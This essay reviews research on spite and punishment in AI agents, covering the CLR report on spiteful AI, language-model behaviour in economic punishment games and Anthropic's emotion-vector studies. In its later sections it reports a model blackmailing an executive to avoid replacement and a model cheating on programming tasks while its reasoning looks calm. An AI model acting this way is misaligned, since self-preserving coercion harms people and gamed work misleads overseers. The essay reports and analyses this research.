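In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue for reducing such tastes. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is motivated to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This covers a general wish to harm others, hostility to a particular group, and vengefulness towards those the agent thinks have wronged it. Their definition is broader than the one used here, which limits "spite" to harm that doesn't depend on any wrong. They still want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes,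 for instrumental reasons.

They worry most about mutually destructive conflict. An agent that values its opponent's losses finds a fight less bad and a victory more rewarding. Suppose a crash in the game of chicken leaves both drivers at −100. A driver who values each unit the other loses at half a unit of his own counts the crash as −50, so he will take a greater risk of crashing.

Two vengeful agents can also start a feud if they disagree about who did wrong. Suppose each can give up 1 unit to make the other lose 6, and counts every unit the other loses as a gain of 0.2. One punishes what it sees as a theft. The other thinks it took only what it was owed, so it sees the punishment as an attack and retaliates. If each considers only its next move, retaliating always gains it 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 units, so neither stops. Each time both retaliate, each loses 7 units.

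A taste for harm could also appear without anyone intending it. Macé and colleagues describe several ways in which training might produce one:

- It makes other agents give in, because they believe the agent will accept large losses in a conflict.
- Developers keep whichever agent scores highest. Paying 1 unit to cost a rival 6 then puts an agent 5 ahead, whether or not the rival did anything wrong.
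- The agent learns from people who often retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
- A narrower tendency learned in training extends to situations where it doesn't belong.

Training may also fail to remove excessive vengeance. The report's example is a group of agents that settle on grim trigger. Nobody defects, so nobody carries out the endless punishment, and training never penalises its harshness. The theft game has the same problem. When punishing takes 1 unit, an agent with a weight of 0.2 and an agent with a weight of 5 deter the same thieves, and they behave identically if nobody steals. But if a thief later steals by mistake when punishing takes 20 units, the first agent lets him go, while the second gives up 20 units to make him lose 6. Abreu's perfectly rational players could ignore proportion because they never made mistakes, but a designer can't assume that agents won't make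 them.

The main argument for keeping some vengefulness is that others might exploit an agent without it. Macé and colleagues accept that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI system that seems less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, partly because competitors may not know what determines the system's preferences, and partly because competitors may have made commitments that don't depend on those preferences. This is plausible, but it also weakens the case for adding vengefulness, because a preference that others can't see does little to deter them.

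If others can inspect the agent, a binding rule can replace a taste for harm, just as it can replace anger, and the rule can also specify the standard of proof and the largest penalty. Somebody has to be able to correct the rule if it turns out badly, but not to cancel it whenever a thief objects. That may be difficult to arrange, but correcting a preference is likely to be harder. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, so a taste for harm could outlast the circumstances that made it useful.

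They are not confident that developers can prevent spite in an AI system whose goals have already gone wrong, and they think that trying is only moderately more likely to help than to do harm. Some of their suggestions take little effort, though, such as judging agents by their own scores instead of their rank, and filtering vengeful examples out of training data. It is harder to tell an agent that punishes to deter from one that enjoys punishing, since both may behave the same way in most tests. Crockett and colleagues' secret punishments suggest one test. If an agent still accepts a loss to harm a wrongdoer who can't offend again, and neither he nor anyone else will ever learn of the punishment, deterrence is probably not its reason.

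## How language models punish, and what emotion has to do with it

Researchers have begun to test artificial agents in the punishment games they use with people. Most of these agents are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, mostly written by people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of research by the company that makes Claude, explains how this could produce something like emotion. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model that represents anger can predict the message better. Developers then train the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the character should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it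 has learned about people.

A language model that punishes a cheat may therefore be reproducing what people do, or what they think one ought to do. It may have learned from descriptions of the same experiment. Its behaviour is evidence about what this kind of training produces, but only weak evidence about what a perfectly rational agent would do. The model also can't exchange the points in these games for anything, so giving them up isn't necessarily a mistake by its own goals, if it has any.

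### Punishing on a stranger's behalf

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people in a game of third-party punishment. One player divides 30 points with another and keeps 15 to 20. An onlooker with 10 points can then reduce the divider's earnings to zero, for a price that varies from 0 to 9 points. Each onlooker made 60 decisions, one for every combination of division and price, and was told that each involved new players. Before and after each decision, the onlooker rated how pleasant and how intense their emotion was on scales from −100 to 100.

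The researchers tested GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since superseded all four. Two of them, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers ran 1,017 agents on each model, 4,068 in all, and gave each agent the age, sex and personality scores of one of 1,017 human participants. Another 142 people took part in follow-up experiments.

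All four models punished more often than people did. At an average price and level of unfairness, the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for a person, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unfair, whereas the models' punishment jumped when the divider kept 16 points instead of 15 and stayed high when the divider kept more than that. People also punished less as the price rose. The models generally responded less to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher.

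Giving up many points to punish isn't irrational in itself. An onlooker who gives up 9 points to take 16 from the divider must value each point he loses at least 9/16 as much as one of her own. If she valued it at 0.2, the weight that MacIntosh's altered victim gave herself, she would give up at most 3.2 points. A model that punishes however many points it must give up could simply have a strong preference for punishing. But no fixed weight explains GPT-3.5's pattern, because an agent willing to give up 8 points for a punishment should also be willing to give up 3 for the same punishment.

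Deterrence can't explain these punishments, since the onlooker never meets the divider again. A wish to make the two players more equal can't explain them either. If the divider keeps 16 points and gives away 14, punishment leaves him with nothing and widens the gap from 2 points to 14. Even after a division of 20 and 10, the gap stays at 10. Nor are they explained by the onlooker's dislike of having less than the divider, since that would also lead her to punish an equal division, which leaves him with 15 points and her with 10.

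That leaves retribution or norm enforcement as the more natural description of what the models did. Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which is that models tend to give the answer they have learned is correct. They may therefore apply a rule that unfairness calls for punishment and adjust little for the circumstances.

### Reported emotions

In the three models other than GPT-3.5, reported emotion predicted punishment more closely than it did in people. With the price of punishing held constant, the correlation between how pleasant an agent's emotion was and how often it punished was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.19 for people. The three models also reported a larger improvement in emotion after punishing than people did. They appear to resemble the angry victim who punishes for satisfaction worth 1.2 units.

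The two reasoning models responded more to the price than the other two did, but their decisions to punish were still closely linked to emotion. When Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision, the pleasantness rating contributed 43 per cent of the prediction for o3-mini and 21 per cent for people. As the price rose, emotion had less influence on people but more on the reasoning models. Perhaps these models punished so readily at low prices that emotion could make a difference only when the price was high.

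To test whether emotion affected the decisions, Liu and colleagues ran the game again without asking for ratings. Asking for ratings made punishment more likely. The increase was about the same in o3-mini as in people, and larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They call this the first causal evidence that language models turn emotion into action.

The experiment shows that asking about emotion increases punishment, but something other than emotion could explain the increase. A language model's earlier output becomes part of the text it continues. Once an agent has written that it feels terrible about a division, punishing the divider is a natural continuation, because upset people often punish in the text it learned from. The question may also imply that emotion ought to matter. When 66 people instead marked the answers to sums on the same grid, they didn't punish more. Filling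 in a grid therefore doesn't explain the effect in people, but the researchers didn't report the same check for the models.

### Whether punishment works on language models

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft by Teo (2026), examines how models respond to being punished, which an onlooker's decisions do not show. In its public goods game, four agents play ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token put in the common pot returns 0.4 to each of them. In one version, an agent can then anonymously spend 1 token to take 3 from another. The agents all ran on Qwen 2.5 models, which had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

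In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. It lowered the agents' contributions slightly at every size:

| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change in punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | +0.07 |
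| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | +0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | +0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

At three of the model sizes, agents that contributed more received clearly more punishment. This resembles the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in people, but retaliation doesn't seem to explain it. The amount of punishment an agent received barely correlated with the amount it imposed in the next round (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12). The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters also targeted high contributors in the first round, before there was anything to retaliate for. The 7-billion-parameter model, however, punished mainly low contributors in that round.

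Teo warns that these targeting patterns varied a lot with model size and the wording of the instructions. The program that read the agents' replies also counted replies it couldn't interpret as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than the results show.

The draft also tests whether the word "punishment" affects the agents, by keeping the payoffs the same and describing the sanction as a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. The harsher word didn't consistently lower contributions, and Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction explains the fall. But the wording sometimes made a large difference. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the final round when the instructions mentioned punishment and 5.9 when they mentioned points. This difference is more than twice as large as the fall that Teo attributes to cost. With a "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model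 contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than it did with no sanction.

Teo argues more generally that a model picks a contribution level that suits the type of game and sticks to it. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the agents' mostly stayed flat or rose. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as the folk theorem would suggest. But it rarely contributed less when the instructions identified the final round, so it wasn't reasoning backwards from the end.

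If this is right, it helps explain why punishment didn't improve cooperation. Punishment deters only those who change their behaviour to avoid it. An agent that keeps contributing the same amount is like the rigid thief in Morris and colleagues' game, whose victim gains nothing by punishing him.

A later study, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), tested twelve models that anyone can download and found a similar failure. Contributions with and without punishment could be compared in nine of them. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four, by as much as 53 per cent of what each agent had available. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. The punishment may have discouraged contributions, though models that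 punish heavily could also differ in other ways. The models tested were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the most capable systems.

### Whether the models follow the payoffs

A model that rejects an unfair offer in the ultimatum game may be punishing the proposer or repeating what people usually do. Bin Tareaf separated these possibilities by changing the game so that a responder who rejects a share of 100 points gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should then reject any offer below 40 and accept any above it.

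Only one of the twelve models did this, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which was also the only one trained for reasoning. It rejected offers of up to 37 points in more than 95 per cent of games. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, when rejecting them would have earned it 40. People tend to reject offers below about a third of the total in the usual game, so Qwen3-32B may have applied their threshold where it made no sense. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

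Two other models rejected almost everything in the usual game, where the offers went up to an even split, so a wish to punish unfairness doesn't explain their rejections. Some choices also depended on details that wouldn't affect a rational agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order. Such a model's responses to a single set of instructions aren't enough to show that it has a taste for punishing.

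### Reasoning models and rewards

Reasoning helped the one model that followed the payoffs, but it doesn't necessarily make models cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the group with sanctions also had a separate allowance, and could spend each token in it to give another member 1 token or take away 3. The instructions explained the rules but didn't give the agents a goal.

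The reasoning models generally contributed less. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about as much as people in the experiment that the researchers adapted. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4, and gave 5 or fewer in 69 per cent of cases. One of its written explanations was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Agents running on o1-mini each earned about 40 tokens a round, compared with 48 for those running on GPT-4o, another ordinary model.

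That explanation was correct for a self-interested player in a group without sanctions, but nobody had told o1-mini to be self-interested. Its training may have taught it to treat a game as a problem of maximising its own score. Reasoning well doesn't require that goal, and an agent that cared about the whole group could use the same skill to cooperate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers trained these models differently in other ways. The researchers ran most models five times, but o1-preview and one version of o3-mini only once, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

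All the models also rewarded more often than they punished. People imposed 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the models' ratios ranged from practically zero for GPT-4o to 0.88 for one version of o3-mini. Rewards waste less in this game, because a reward moves 1 token from one member to another, whereas a punishment destroys 4, including the token spent to impose it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence or merely favour positive interactions. In the groups that cooperated well, the ratios may also be low because there were few free riders to punish.

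A model may prefer to reward good behaviour when it can, but punish readily when it has no other way to respond to unfairness. That could reconcile this preference for rewards with the eager punishment in *Outraged AI*, where o3-mini also took part, because onlookers in that game could only punish or do nothing.

### Looking for emotion inside the model

All these studies rely on what models do or write, and the two don't always agree. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, altered models' internal activity along directions associated with traits such as altruism and forgiveness. This systematically changed both the models' choices and the reasons they gave, but sometimes the reasons didn't match the choices. A model's account of its anger is therefore weak evidence that anger caused it to punish.

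Anthropic looked for emotions in the internal activity of one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers followed these steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding".
2. They had the model write short stories in which characters experience each emotion.
3. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity.
4. For each emotion, they identified a characteristic pattern of activity, which they call an emotion vector.

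The researchers then checked that the vectors responded to more than particular words. In one test, a user tells the model how much Tylenol he has taken and asks for advice. As they raised the dose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, although only the number in the message changed. The "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, low-income people who spent heavily. This is closer to what Elster calls indignation than to a victim's anger, because the people at risk were strangers.

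To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model was working, a technique called steering. For example, strengthening the vector for a pleasant emotion while the model read about one of several activities made it more likely to prefer that activity. This is better evidence of cause and effect than asking for emotion ratings, because the researchers change the internal state directly.

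### Blackmail and anger

Anthropic also used steering in a test of whether the model would blackmail someone. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it with another system, and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. Across a set of similar scenarios, an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone in 22 per cent of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it.

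A moderate increase in the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but with a large increase, the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so had nothing left to threaten the executive with.

This fits fairly well with the difference between using a threat and lashing out. The very angry model did harm that its target couldn't avoid by complying, like the automatic device that punished too many honest people to deter thieves. The executive had a reason to keep the old system only if doing so would protect his secret, and the model revealed the secret before he could decide.

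The comparison has several limits. The test measured how often the model blackmailed people, not whether they gave in, so it doesn't show that moderate anger made the threats more convincing. The model may just have become more willing to cause harm. Very strong steering might also disrupt a model's planning in general, in which case anger itself wouldn't explain the lost leverage. And revealing the affair is a mistake only if the model's goal was to avoid replacement, since an agent that mainly wanted the executive to suffer would have achieved its goal.

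The scenario isn't a clear case of punishment either. The executive hadn't wronged the model by deciding to replace it, unless the model had a right to its job. The model was closer to the extortionist in the theft game than to the victim. Weakening the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common, which suggests that something like fear normally made the model less likely to blackmail.

Anthropic notes that it ran the experiment on an unreleased version of the model and that the released version rarely blackmails anyone. It also cautions that the findings don't show whether the model feels or experiences anything.

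### How much the vectors resemble emotions

Anthropic calls these patterns functional emotions because they influence behaviour in some of the ways emotions do. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a 2026 critique of the claim, compares the findings with research on the brain. One objection is that the same human emotion can involve different patterns of brain activity on different occasions, whereas Claude has a consistent pattern for each emotion. Another is that the vectors change the model's output but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in living things.

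The first objection matters less, since a machine could have functional emotions without working like a brain. The second is more serious because it concerns what the state does. In Simon's theory, an emotion interrupts whatever the agent is doing and gives it a new goal, and making one kind of response more likely is only part of that.

Anthropic also found that the vectors mainly track the emotion most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write, rather than a lasting mood. If Claude is telling a story, they may follow a character's emotions for a while and then return to Claude's own. An "angry" vector therefore doesn't stay active between encounters as a grudge would, though it could become active again whenever the model reads about the original wrong. A potential thief who knew this might expect to escape punishment if the model kept no record of the theft.

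An emotion vector can also affect behaviour without showing in what the model writes. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the model programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning looked calm and methodical. An onlooker agent in *Outraged AI* might likewise give a calm rating while an anger-like state influenced its decision, or report outrage only because the question prompted it to.

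Liu and colleagues suggest that researchers look for emotion-related activity inside models while the models decide whether to punish. Steering could test directly whether such activity affects the decision. If strengthening an "angry" vector made an onlooker agent give up more points to punish the same unfair division, even when nobody had asked about its emotions, that would be much better evidence than the agent's own ratings. Researchers could also check whether the agent began to punish people who had divided the points equally, which would distinguish a stronger reaction to unfairness from a general readiness to do harm.
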